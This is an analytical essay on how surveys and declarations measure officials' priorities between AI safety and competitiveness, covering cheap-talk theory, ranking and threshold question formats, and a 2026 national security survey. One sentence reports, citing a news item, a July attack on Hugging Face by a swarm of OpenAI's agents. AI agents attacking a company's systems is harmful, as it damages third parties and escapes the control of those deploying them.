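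Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people revealed less as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but often more than they would in its most informative equilibrium. The researchers also had eight language models play the sender, and most announced the true state plus their bias, which the receiver could undo by subtracting a constant. If officials exaggerated in the same way, a pollster who knew the usual amount could correct for it. But nobody knows the amount, and on a five-point scale the exaggerated answers would pile up at 5.

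### Why a ranking can be credible when a rating is not

Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller is paid the same for either and wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing if the seller praises both. But the seller can credibly say which one is better, because the seller doesn't care which one the buyer picks. If the buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected value of the better one is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a good chosen blindly. The buyer's alternative to buying is also equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, so the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

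An official who wants to look equally committed to safety and competitiveness reveals nothing by rating both as very important, but may reveal something by ranking one first. This depends on the official not caring which one the audience believes comes first. An official addressing safety campaigners would rank safety first regardless of their actual priority, so the ranking would be no more credible than the rating.

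### Lying, social desirability and hypothetical bias

Cheap talk describes the conditions under which someone speaks, and a cheap-talk statement can be true. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, so nobody lies in the equilibrium with b = 0.1, where every official who claims a concern above 0.3 has one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Most people fall between the two because they can lie but dislike it. In the model in Farrell and Gibbons' *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), who is listening also matters, which is relevant to the surveys discussed below. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), small costs of lying are enough to make communication fully informative. That is some reason to trust officials' answers, though even honest answers will be vague if the question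 is vague.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It is one possible source of the bias b, and it can operate without deliberate strategy.

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. It can occur even when people have nobody to impress, because imagining a payment is easier than making one. In 2005 the economist James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that measured both hypothetical and actual willingness to pay, and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual of 1.35. At that ratio, someone who says they would give $135 gives $100. Those studies concerned people spending their own money, so it is unknown whether officials overstate their willingness to accept delays or costs by a similar amount.

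### Cheap talk scripts

Survey researchers also use "cheap talk" in a sense unrelated to the Crawford-Sobel model, for a script that warns people about hypothetical bias. In 1999 the economists Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor tested whether such a script could remove the bias. Participants voted on whether everyone in the room should contribute $10 to a public good, such as a conservation charity. The vote was binding in some groups and hypothetical in others. Before some of the hypothetical votes, the script told participants that people tend to vote yes more often when no money is at stake, and asked them to vote as though they would have to pay. With the script, hypothetical votes closely matched real ones.

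Later tests were less encouraging. John List found in 2001 that a script lowered the hypothetical bids of ordinary collectors at a sports card auction but not those of experienced dealers. Murphy, Thomas Stevens and Darryl Weatherhead repeated the voting experiment with different payments, and the script worked only when the payments were higher. In a study of household recycling, David Aadland and Arthur Caplan found that a short, neutral script seemed to make the bias worse. A script is easy to add to a survey of policymakers, but legislators are more like List's dealers than his collectors, since they weigh trade-offs for a living. Warning them that officials tend to overstate their support for AI safety would also reveal which way the researcher expected their answers to move.

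### Does the model apply to a confidential survey?

If nobody will see an individual's answers, an official has no one to impress. The bias b should then be zero, and the theory predicts complete honesty. On this view, cheap talk can explain what officials say in speeches but not how they answer confidential polls.

Confidentiality doesn't always remove the audience. An interviewer hears the answers in a telephone or face-to-face survey, and an aide may fill in an online one. In a small legislature, a table broken down by party can come close to identifying individuals, as might have happened with the 27 members of the Welsh Senedd whom Savanta interviewed. Respondents may also want to think of themselves as responsible people, which can affect their answers even when nobody else sees them.

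The more interesting audience is whoever reads the published totals. A member who favors a policy has a reason to push up a figure that campaigners will cite. Suppose a pollster asks 100 members to rate AI safety from 0 to 10 and publishes the average. One member's honest answer is 7, and that member wants the average to be 7 but expects the other 99 to average 6. That member's best answer is 10, which makes the average 6.04 instead of 6.01. A yes/no question leaves much less room for this, so the longer scales that researchers use to reduce ceiling effects make exaggeration easier.

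Published polls usually have several audiences, which can make answers more or less informative. Farrell and Gibbons showed that a second audience may discipline a speaker, and an official who knows that both campaigners and AI companies will read the results may answer more moderately. But *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives an example in which adding a witness raises a speaker's bias from δ to δ + δ². A bias of 0.08 would become 0.0864, just enough to reduce the number of possible messages from three to two.

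Still, few members are likely to calculate like this during a ten-minute questionnaire, when theirs is only one answer in a hundred. Strategic exaggeration is probably a minor problem in confidential polls. But the model assumes that the sender knows the true state, and an official who has never considered how much delay or cost they would accept doesn't know it. They can sincerely say that AI safety is very important, and because the answer has no consequences for them, they have no reason to work out what they would accept.

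### List experiments

A list experiment protects respondents better than a promise of confidentiality. The researcher splits the sample at random and shows one half four policies, asking only how many they support. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as ending safety tests that slow down domestic AI companies. If the first half supports 2.1 policies on average and the second half 2.5, about 40 percent support the sensitive policy. The researcher cannot tell which individuals do, except when someone shown all five policies supports all of them or none.

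This protection requires a large sample. With 100 legislators, 50 in each half, and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is about 39 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a direct question. Reducing the 39-point margin to 10 would take more than 1,500 respondents, over twice the membership of the House of Commons.

Even with enough respondents, a list experiment only removes the reason to hide an opinion. Legislators still give up nothing by counting mandatory testing among the policies they support. If a list experiment and a direct question both found 95 percent support for AI safety, a researcher could rule out much of the social desirability bias but would still not know what any legislator would give up for it.

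### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that is expensive for someone who does not mean it and less expensive for someone who does. Suppose that a reputation as a champion of AI safety is worth 10 units to any minister. A speech costs nothing, so every minister gives one. A public promise to resign unless a testing bill reaches a vote this year might cost 4 units to a minister who intends to push the bill and 15 to one who doesn't. Only the first minister gains by making the promise, so making it reveals an intention to push the bill. If it cost both of them 4 units, both would make it.

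*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send costly signals. They can tie their hands, by ensuring that their own public will punish them if they fail to follow through, or sink costs, by paying up front, for example to mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by limiting their own ability to back out.

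The resignation promise is an example of tying hands, and using scarce parliamentary time on the bill is a sunk cost. The letter from British MPs and peers on banning superintelligence is a weak example of tying hands, since signatories who later vote against a ban will have to explain why. The government did not want to support a ban, so signing was probably riskier for a governing-party MP hoping for promotion than for an opposition member.

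Hand-tying works only if someone notices when the promise is broken. A vague promise is hard to break, and voters seldom follow technical AI legislation. Statements about AI risk by members of Congress have the same weakness.

### The AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

Governments have issued joint declarations at a series of international AI summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks and to meet again, but accepted no limits on developing AI and no penalties.

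| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A shared account of the risks, joint research, more summits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work toward common thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China but not the US or Britain | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI |
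| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international bodies, including the US, Britain and China | Voluntary principles under seven headings |

The New Delhi text is close to pure cheap talk. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments and that 86 countries and two international organizations endorsed it at first. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organizations. A draft published by the Council of the EU refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", and CADE Project's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* also describes the adopted principles as voluntary.

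All members of the G7 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) notes, including the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Their refusals were more informative than most of the signatures, because signing would have required so little of them. But the two governments gave different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. So at least one of the refusals did not reflect a lack of interest in AI safety. Signing in New Delhi does not show that either government had become more concerned about AI safety, since the text required no change of policy.

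The most demanding pledge at any of these summits came from companies. In Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit, and four more joined later. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework, so the pledge was not cheap talk in the strict sense. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the promise required little of them and was better evidence about the other signatories. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two further company commitments, made in New Delhi, as voluntary.

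Britain and the United States also took a costlier step around the time of the Bletchley summit by announcing AI safety institutes, which required money and staff. Both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025, but the institutes continued to test models. What the institutes could do is better evidence than the declaration of how seriously either government took AI risk.

An agreement to found an organization can also bind governments more than a declaration does. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that institutions may influence states both by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says will promote international cooperation and governance. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global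 AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. They signed during what Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes as a growing split between the United States and China. For many founders, the main cost of joining may be friction with Washington. Joining despite that cost reveals something about a country's diplomatic alignment, but little about how much it worries about AI.

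The most recent text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 10, 2026, which the Dutch foreign ministry released as a diplomatic statement (Government.nl, 2026). It opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The governments behind it accept a responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions while fostering research, innovation and widespread adoption. The opening paragraphs don't indicate which aim should give way when the two conflict, so a government that puts safety first and one that puts competitiveness first could both sincerely endorse them.

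## Forced trade-off questions

Forced trade-off questions make officials choose between aims that a summit declaration lists without ranking. The answers are still cheap talk, but officials can't give every aim the top rating, which reduces ceiling effects.

### Five formats and what they recover

Forced trade-off questions include either/or choices, rankings, best-worst scaling, points allocations and thresholds. Suppose Reyes and Cole sit on a budget committee and have private views on how much good an extra $10 million would do in each of four AI programs. On a scale where each member's values add up to 100, Reyes puts safety testing at 40, cyber defense at 30, computing capacity for researchers at 20 and AI in public services at 10. Cole's values are 28, 27, 26 and 19. The table shows how they would answer questions in four of these formats.

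| Question | Reyes | Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing or computing capacity? | Safety testing | Safety testing |
| Rank all four | Testing, cyber defense, computing, public services | The same |
| Pick the best and the worst | Testing best, public services worst | The same |
| Divide 100 points | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 28, 27, 26, 19 |

An either/or question shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. If one policymaker values safety testing twice as highly as computing capacity and another barely prefers it, both would give the same answer. Repeating the question with increasing drawbacks to safety testing, such as longer delays to new models, would show where each of them switches. Ranking four programs allows 24 possible answers, compared with two for an either/or question, but it still doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one program to another.

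In best-worst scaling, respondents see a few items at a time and pick only the most and least important. According to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), Louviere developed the method in 1991. With four items, the two picks reveal the order within five of the six possible pairs. For example, if a respondent sees safety testing, cyber defense, computing capacity and public services, and picks safety testing as most important and public services as least, only the order of cyber defense and computing capacity remains unknown.

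Longer lists need several sets. In *Gamification with Purpose* (2025), a study of what motivates people who learn online, each participant saw ten game elements in 15 sets of four and made 30 picks. Each element appeared six times. The simplest way to score an item is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) applies this method to old records of wildlife. The score runs from −1 to 1 and can hide disagreement. If 40 of 100 legislators pick safety testing as best and 40 pick it as worst, its score is 0, the same as a program that nobody picks as best or worst.

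In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that best-worst scaling was significantly more reliable than rating scales for the same total number of judgments. But their participants judged the strength of sentiment in language, where disagreement is mostly noise, whereas much of the disagreement among legislators about priorities is what the researcher wants to measure.

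A points allocation shows how much more a respondent values one priority than another, so it is the only format in the table that separates Reyes from Cole. But respondents may not agree on what a point means. Those who treat points as shares of a real budget may give safety testing few points because it is cheap, even if they consider it the most important program.

A threshold question fixes a benefit and finds the largest cost or risk that the respondent would accept for it. Suppose that a policy brings a benefit worth B unless a catastrophe happens, in which case the loss is L. If r is the chance of catastrophe, an official who weighs expected gains and losses accepts the policy as long as (1 − r)B is at least rL. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

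r = B / (B + L).

A limit of 1 percent means the official considers the catastrophe 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, and a limit of 5 percent means 19 times. This ratio is an exchange rate between two goods, which a legislator needs when deciding on a bill. But the same limit can come from someone who especially fears catastrophe or from someone who expects little benefit from AI.

### Ratings and rankings compared

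The standard comparison of ratings and rankings is *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985), which used an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, on the qualities parents value in children. The working-paper version, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, describes the experiment in detail. One group of 655 parents picked the three most desirable of 13 qualities and the best of those three, then the three least important and the least important of all. Another 318 parents rated each quality on a five-point scale.

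The two methods put the qualities in nearly the same order. Honesty came first in both, and the correlation between the two orders was 0.966, where 1 would mean identical. A pollster who only wants to know how a parliament as a whole orders its priorities could therefore probably use either format. But the parents who gave ratings were less selective, calling about 4.4 of the 13 qualities "extremely important" on average. Neatness and cleanliness made the top three for 6 percent of the parents who ranked, while 25 percent of those who rated called it extremely important.

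The rankings and ratings gave very different pictures of individual parents. The rankings placed parents along a single line, from those who valued self-direction (good judgment, curiosity) to those who valued conformity (obedience, good manners). In the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively, so parents who valued self-direction highly also tended to value conformity highly. Alwin and Krosnick attributed this to some people rating everything high while others don't, which makes opposing values look compatible.

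Alwin and Krosnick then separated this habit from the parents' values statistically. Education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44 percent of the variation in the ranked values and 27 percent in the rated ones. They saw this as favoring rankings, but cautioned against generalizing beyond similar questions. The test also did not measure whether rankings predict behavior better, since nobody observed how the parents raised their children.

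Other evidence favors ratings. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) reported that ratings had superior validity. By one estimate, rankings also take about three times as long. A compromise is to have respondents pick the most and least important items before they rate the whole list. In experiments on personal values, this spread the ratings out more than rating alone did.

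Rankings also make items negatively correlated on average. Each person's ranks add up to the same total, so moving one item up must move another down. If the list contains only safety and competitiveness, the correlation between their ranks is exactly −1 whatever the respondents think. With four items whose ranks vary equally, the average correlation between pairs is −1/3. Rankings therefore can't show that officials see safety and competitiveness as rivals.

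Some respondents order a list at random. *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences* (Atsusaka and Kim, 2025) aims to correct the resulting error. Suppose that half of attentive legislators put safety first among four programs, but that one legislator in five answers at random. The survey would then show 45 percent putting safety first (40 points from the attentive legislators and 5 from the others). If the inattentive legislators instead left the list in the order they saw it, and safety was at the top, the figure would be 60 percent. Researchers can prevent this second error by shuffling the list for each respondent.

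### Rankings do not show how much someone cares

Suppose Hart, a legislator, would score AI safety 9 out of 10 and AI competitiveness 8, while a colleague, Novak, would score them 3 and 2. Both would rank safety first and choose it in an either/or question. Hart might spend a year of committee time on an AI bill while Novak might not attend the hearing, and neither question would reveal that difference.

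A points allocation can make the problem worse. If both legislators divide 100 points in proportion to their scores, Hart gives safety 53 points and Novak gives it 60, so Novak looks like the stronger supporter. Best-worst scaling has the same limit. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) describes how analysts turn best and worst picks into values that measure only relative importance and can be scaled to add up to 100.

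Ratings would distinguish Hart from Novak, but Hart may just be a generous rater. Some researchers remove such differences by subtracting each person's average rating from their answers. This would leave both legislators with +0.5 for safety and −0.5 for competitiveness, removing the difference in how much they care along with any difference in rating habits.

A better solution is to include an item unrelated to AI in the ranking. If both legislators would score road repair 6, Hart ranks it below every AI policy and Novak ranks it above them all. Someone who scores everything generously would score road repair generously too, so the comparison does not depend on how each person uses the scale. Surveys about AI rarely include such an item, so they can show which AI policies officials prefer but not whether officials would put any of them on a crowded agenda.

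### The national security survey of 2026

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is useful for studying these formats because the same people answered agreement items, rankings, a points task and a threshold question. The researchers planned to measure trade-offs from the start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists "policymakers' risk appetites given tradeoffs" among the project's aims.

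Most of the 111 respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of those with government experience had served in the Defense Department, while 17 percent, or about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress. The results are therefore mainly about people who advise on and carry out security policy, and much less about legislators.

The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, which leaves roughly 25 to 45 seconds per question, enough to agree with a statement but not much time to weigh a difficult trade-off. All respondents saw the answer options in the same order, so options near the top of a list may have gained some support. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt more pressure to give respectable answers.

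Even this group found numerical questions difficult. For each AI milestone, respondents gave an early date, a best guess and a late date, and 19 of the 111 put the dates in an impossible order. The researchers found no errors in the points task, but the survey software checked answers as people entered them, so a correct total is little evidence of careful thought.

| Subject | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
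| Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | Proposed red line | 96% agreed |
| AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems | Proposed red line | 89% agreed |
| AI can infer sensitive information from open sources | Agreement | 87% agreed |
| Top threats from AI to US national security | Pick and rank three | Misuse by adversaries 72%, automated disinformation 51%, two others 39% each |
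| Speed of AI development or safety | Five-point trade-off | Balanced 38%, safety 32%, speed 29% |
| Kind of AI system to prioritize | One of four | 28%, 28%, 22% and 10% |
| Best way to regulate AI cyber risks (42 respondents) | One of several | Mixed federal and sector rules 36%, sector rules 31%, federal rules 26% |
| Funding for AI combined with six technologies | 100 points | Software and cybersecurity 22, the others close to an even share |

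Ninety-six percent of respondents agreed with keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, which is already US policy. Support was lower for red lines that would restrict more of what armed forces and intelligence agencies might want to do. Seventy percent would stop AI from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states, 56 percent would ban lethal autonomy without human authorization, and 52 percent would ban AI in mass surveillance. Respondents could support every red line, so these percentages show how widely they accepted each restriction but not which they would give up first.

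The survey also shows that agreement can reveal little about priorities. While 87 percent agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, only 6 percent put this among their top three threats. These answers are compatible, because someone can believe that AI has an ability and still worry more about three other things. The Institute for Security and Technology, however, suggests that a lack of technical expertise may explain the mismatch.

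In one question that came close to setting safety against competitiveness, respondents ranked their top three concerns about AI in the military. Decisions moving too fast for human command came first, lethal systems acting without human authorization came second, and adversaries' AI eroding US technological superiority came third. A first place earned three points, a second place two and a third place one, so 60 third places counted as much as 20 first places. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how many people considered a concern most urgent.

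The question about kinds of AI systems forced a clearer choice among four combinations of high or low autonomy and general or narrow purpose. Only 10 percent of respondents would prioritize highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, compared with about 25 percent if everyone had picked at random. The question did not mention what the United States might lose if a rival built such systems first, so the result is better evidence that respondents were uncomfortable with these systems than that they would forgo them.

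### How 93 percent became a consensus on regulation

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 93 percent of the cyber respondents favored some regulatory standard. This figure combines three answers to a question about which regulatory approach would be most effective. Of the 42 respondents, about 15 chose a mix of federal baselines and sector rules, about 13 chose sector-specific standards, and about 11 chose mandatory federal requirements across sectors. An official who opposed new rules but thought sector standards would work better than federal ones could have chosen the sector option and been counted in the 93 percent.

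The Institute's press release goes further and reports that 93 percent favored mandatory regulations, but only the federal option, which 26 percent chose, has "mandatory" in its published description. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive instead reported the split, which is more useful to anyone drafting legislation, because a bill has to settle who writes the rules and whom they cover. The two leading approaches were only about two people apart. Even this question included no downside to regulation, so it measured which design respondents preferred but not what they would give up for any of them.

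### What "balanced" hides

On speed and safety, 2 percent of respondents strongly prioritized speed, 27 percent leaned toward speed, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 20 percent leaned toward safety and 12 percent strongly prioritized safety. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the balance is slightly skewed toward caution. Scoring the answers from −2 (strongly prioritized speed) to +2 (strongly prioritized safety) gives an average of +0.13, mostly because of the 12 percent who strongly prioritized safety.

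The group that chose the balanced option is large enough to have reversed the result. If all 111 people answered, about 42 chose the middle, 36 the safety side and 32 the speed side. If the survey had offered no middle option and 25 of those 42 had chosen speed, speed would have led safety by 57 to 53.

People can also choose "balanced" for different reasons. An official who likes current policy could call it balanced. Another might want mandatory testing and consider that a moderate demand. A third might never have thought about the question and pick the middle as the safest answer. Respondents did disagree sharply in the open comments, where some emphasized winning the competition and others would move resources into arms control even if that meant less AI capability.

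Attaching numbers to the alternatives is better than removing the middle option, which would force people with no preference to invent one. For example, a researcher could describe a six-month delay that cuts the chance of a serious accident from 4 to 2 percent, and then vary the length of the delay. Officials who favored balance would have to decide whether the smaller risk was worth the wait, and the longest delay they accepted would show how they balance speed against safety.

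### A points task without a safety option

Respondents also divided 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. The combination with software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, compared with an even share of 16.7. The other five (biotechnology, quantum technology, robotics, sensors and autonomous weapons) each averaged within two points of an even share. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues checked whether these averages concealed two opposing camps and found that most people had spread their points across nearly all six areas.

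The near-even split may reflect a sincere belief that all six deserve support. But people with no firm view also tend to split points evenly, and in that case their answers depend heavily on how the researchers drew up the list. Someone who splits evenly would give safety 14 points if the researchers added a single item for safety testing, but 33 points if they added testing, monitoring and incident response as three separate items.

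Since safety was not an option, the task does not show how many points respondents would have taken from these technologies and given to safety. Cybersecurity could help prevent some misuse of AI, but a respondent could also favor it as a way to gain an advantage over rivals. And unlike decisions about a real budget, allocating points left no program short of money.

### How much catastrophic risk is acceptable

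A threshold question came closest to measuring an exchange rate. It asked how large a risk of catastrophe, meaning the deaths of at least 10 million people, society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one, which leaves about 15 percent with a limit between 1 and 5 percent. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe before 2050. Forty percent put it at 5 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 10 percent or more.

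By the formula above, a limit below 1 percent means that the catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as AI leadership is good. Twelve percent of respondents accepted a risk of 20 percent or more, which would make the catastrophe at most four times as bad. Some of them may expect AI leadership to save millions of lives or prevent a war, and others may not have thought through a one-in-five chance of 10 million deaths.

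Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them (45 percent) estimated the risk in a higher band than their own limit, 9 (16 percent) in the same band and 22 (39 percent) in a lower band. The first two groups together make up the survey's headline finding, that 61 percent judged the risk to be at or above their own limit. The press release reports the 61 percent without mentioning that it is based on only half of the sample. The share in the full sample could be anywhere from 31 percent, if none of the other 55 respondents would have judged the risk that high, to 80 percent, if all of them would have.

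Those who would not name a limit are a substantial part of the missing half. Some may have had no idea, and others may have objected to putting a number on deaths. The answer may also depend on things the question left out, such as whether a rival would take the same risk anyway. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that Cold War risk analyses established accepted thresholds for nuclear systems, while governments have yet to agree on any for AI. Officials therefore had no established figure to use. It would be unjustified to count these people as opponents of any risk or to assume that they would have answered like everyone else.

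Wide answer bands can also hide the difference between the risk an official expects and the risk they would accept. An official who estimates the risk at 4 percent but would accept only 1.5 percent counts as "at" their limit, because both figures fall in the same band. So does an official who estimates 1.5 percent and would accept 4 percent. The lowest band is even less precise, because it combines a risk of 0.9 percent with a risk of one in a million. Bands can also separate answers that are practically equal, so an estimate of 5 percent counts as above a limit of 4.9 percent.

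Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe the threshold question in two ways. In their text, respondents chose the level of risk society should accept, but in a chart caption, they chose the level at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. If the caption is right, the nine people in the same band had reached a risk they considered unacceptable, and 61 percent is the right figure. If the text is right, some of the nine were within their limits, and only 45 percent had clearly exceeded them.

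A more basic problem is that the two questions measured different risks. The estimate covered AI catastrophes from any source, including a rival's systems, while the limit concerned the risk worth taking for AI leadership. If an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent if the United States pursues leadership and 4 percent if it doesn't, the pursuit adds only 1 percentage point. An official with a limit of 2 percent could then consistently support going ahead, even though the 5 percent estimate exceeds that limit.

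Public descriptions of the survey have blurred some of these distinctions. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026), Tkeshelashvili describes the 61 percent result as about humans losing control of AI, although the catastrophe question also covered deliberate misuse. According to the press release, 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

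The published results also do not show whether the people who put the risk above their own limits were the ones who leaned toward safety over speed. The two groups are similar in size, at 34 and about 36 people, but they could overlap almost completely or hardly at all. A table crossing the two questions would show the overlap, and the Institute has invited other researchers to help analyze the data.

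## Whether safety and competitiveness really compete

Security professionals split almost evenly between speed and safety when the Institute for Security and Technology asked them to choose. Such a split reveals their priorities only if the question resembles a choice they would really face, which requires five things to be true:

- At the margin, more safety means less competitiveness.
- Respondents believe this.
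- The wording favors neither aim.
- No option lets respondents avoid the choice.
- Respondents would give the same answer after hearing more.

To check the last three, researchers have to ask similar people differently worded versions of a question. They have rarely done so with policymakers, so most of the evidence below comes from US polls of the public. These polls show how far wording can move answers. Policymakers' answers may move less, because they have already heard most of the arguments.

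### Where the two aims conflict

The usual argument that safety and competitiveness conflict is that delay hands the lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, attributes this argument to President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that the side with the better AI model will hold a decisive advantage in future wars, and that all other national security priorities depend on the US lead.

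The opposing view is that safety supports leadership. Cybersecurity that keeps criminals from getting a model also keeps foreign governments from stealing it. Accidents can slow an industry more than tests do. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Trump's hands-off approach came under more pressure after several security breaches, including a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then promised to slow development of the most advanced models.

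Safety rules might also increase AI use by raising public trust, but the evidence is mixed. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 46 percent of AI users trust AI to make fair decisions, compared with 31 percent of all adults, but using AI may lead people to trust it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that use had risen over the past year while trust stayed low.

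Polling on data centers provides better evidence. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred banning local data centers to allowing them with no AI rules, by 57 to 21 percent. When the data centers came with guardrails, voters preferred them to a ban by 47 to 38 percent. Rules may therefore make residents more willing to accept the infrastructure that AI leadership requires, although these guardrails also included job protections such as retraining.

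Both views can be right at different points. Suppose a serious accident would set American developers back 26 weeks, and testing lowers the chance of one as follows.

| Testing before release | Chance of a serious accident | Expected setback from accidents | Total expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 7.8 weeks | 7.8 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 10% | 2.6 weeks | 6.6 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 4% | 1.0 weeks | 9.0 weeks |
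| 12 weeks | 2% | 0.5 weeks | 12.5 weeks |

The first four weeks of testing reduce both the risk and the expected delay, so an official who cares only about the lead should still support them. The next four weeks cut the risk from 10 to 4 percent but add about 2.4 weeks of delay, so the official has to choose between safety and speed only at this stage. A question about "more testing" with no stated starting point will mix officials who think they are in the first row with officials who think they are in the third.

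These numbers are based on an accident that slows only American developers. If the accident led every government, including China's, to impose the same 26-week halt, the halt would not change the gap between the two countries. Each week of testing would then shorten the American lead by a full week. Whether safety and competitiveness conflict thus depends partly on how China would react to an American accident, and officials can reasonably disagree about that.

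The complementarity argument limits what forced-choice questions can show but doesn't make them useless. A researcher can ask about a delay so long that few people would expect its benefits to competitiveness to outweigh its harms. Even aims that support each other compete for committee time and staff, so a legislature has to decide which to take up first.

### What respondents believe they are giving up

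People who choose safety reveal a priority only if they believe it requires giving something up. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent (80 plus 79, minus 100) must have given both answers. Vigers and Lall conclude that Americans prefer safety despite wanting to lead, but many of these respondents may doubt that rules would make the country lose its lead.

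Many may not see slower development as a drawback either. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view in September 2026, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. In a February 2026 Change Research poll of 1,741 registered voters, 43 percent expected AI to change their lives for the worse and 25 percent for the better. For people with these concerns, slower development is another reason to choose safety.

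"Losing the lead" is a drawback only to respondents who think the United States is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 12 percent of adults thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and 33 percent were unsure. Trump, by contrast, has said that the United States is leading China "by a lot", according to *People around the world see a winner on AI*. A respondent who thinks China is already ahead has to guess what the pollster means by "losing the lead".

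One defense of these questions is that "even if" tells respondents to assume the cost, and people can reason about things they don't expect. But the pollster can't tell whether they did. It would help to ask respondents first whether they think the policy would weaken the country's position. Suppose that 50 of 100 officials think mandatory tests would cost the United States its lead and 50 do not. If 28 of the first group and 48 of the second support the tests, overall support is 76 percent, but support among those who see a cost is 56 percent. Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because some opponents of regulation may say that it costs the lead only because they oppose it.

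### How the stated cost moves the majority

Gallup asked its question for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. One option was to maintain rules on data security and AI safety "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". The other was to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. Each option included a drawback, and the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's bias toward safety. But "maintaining" rules sounds like keeping something that already works, and Gallup didn't specify which rules.

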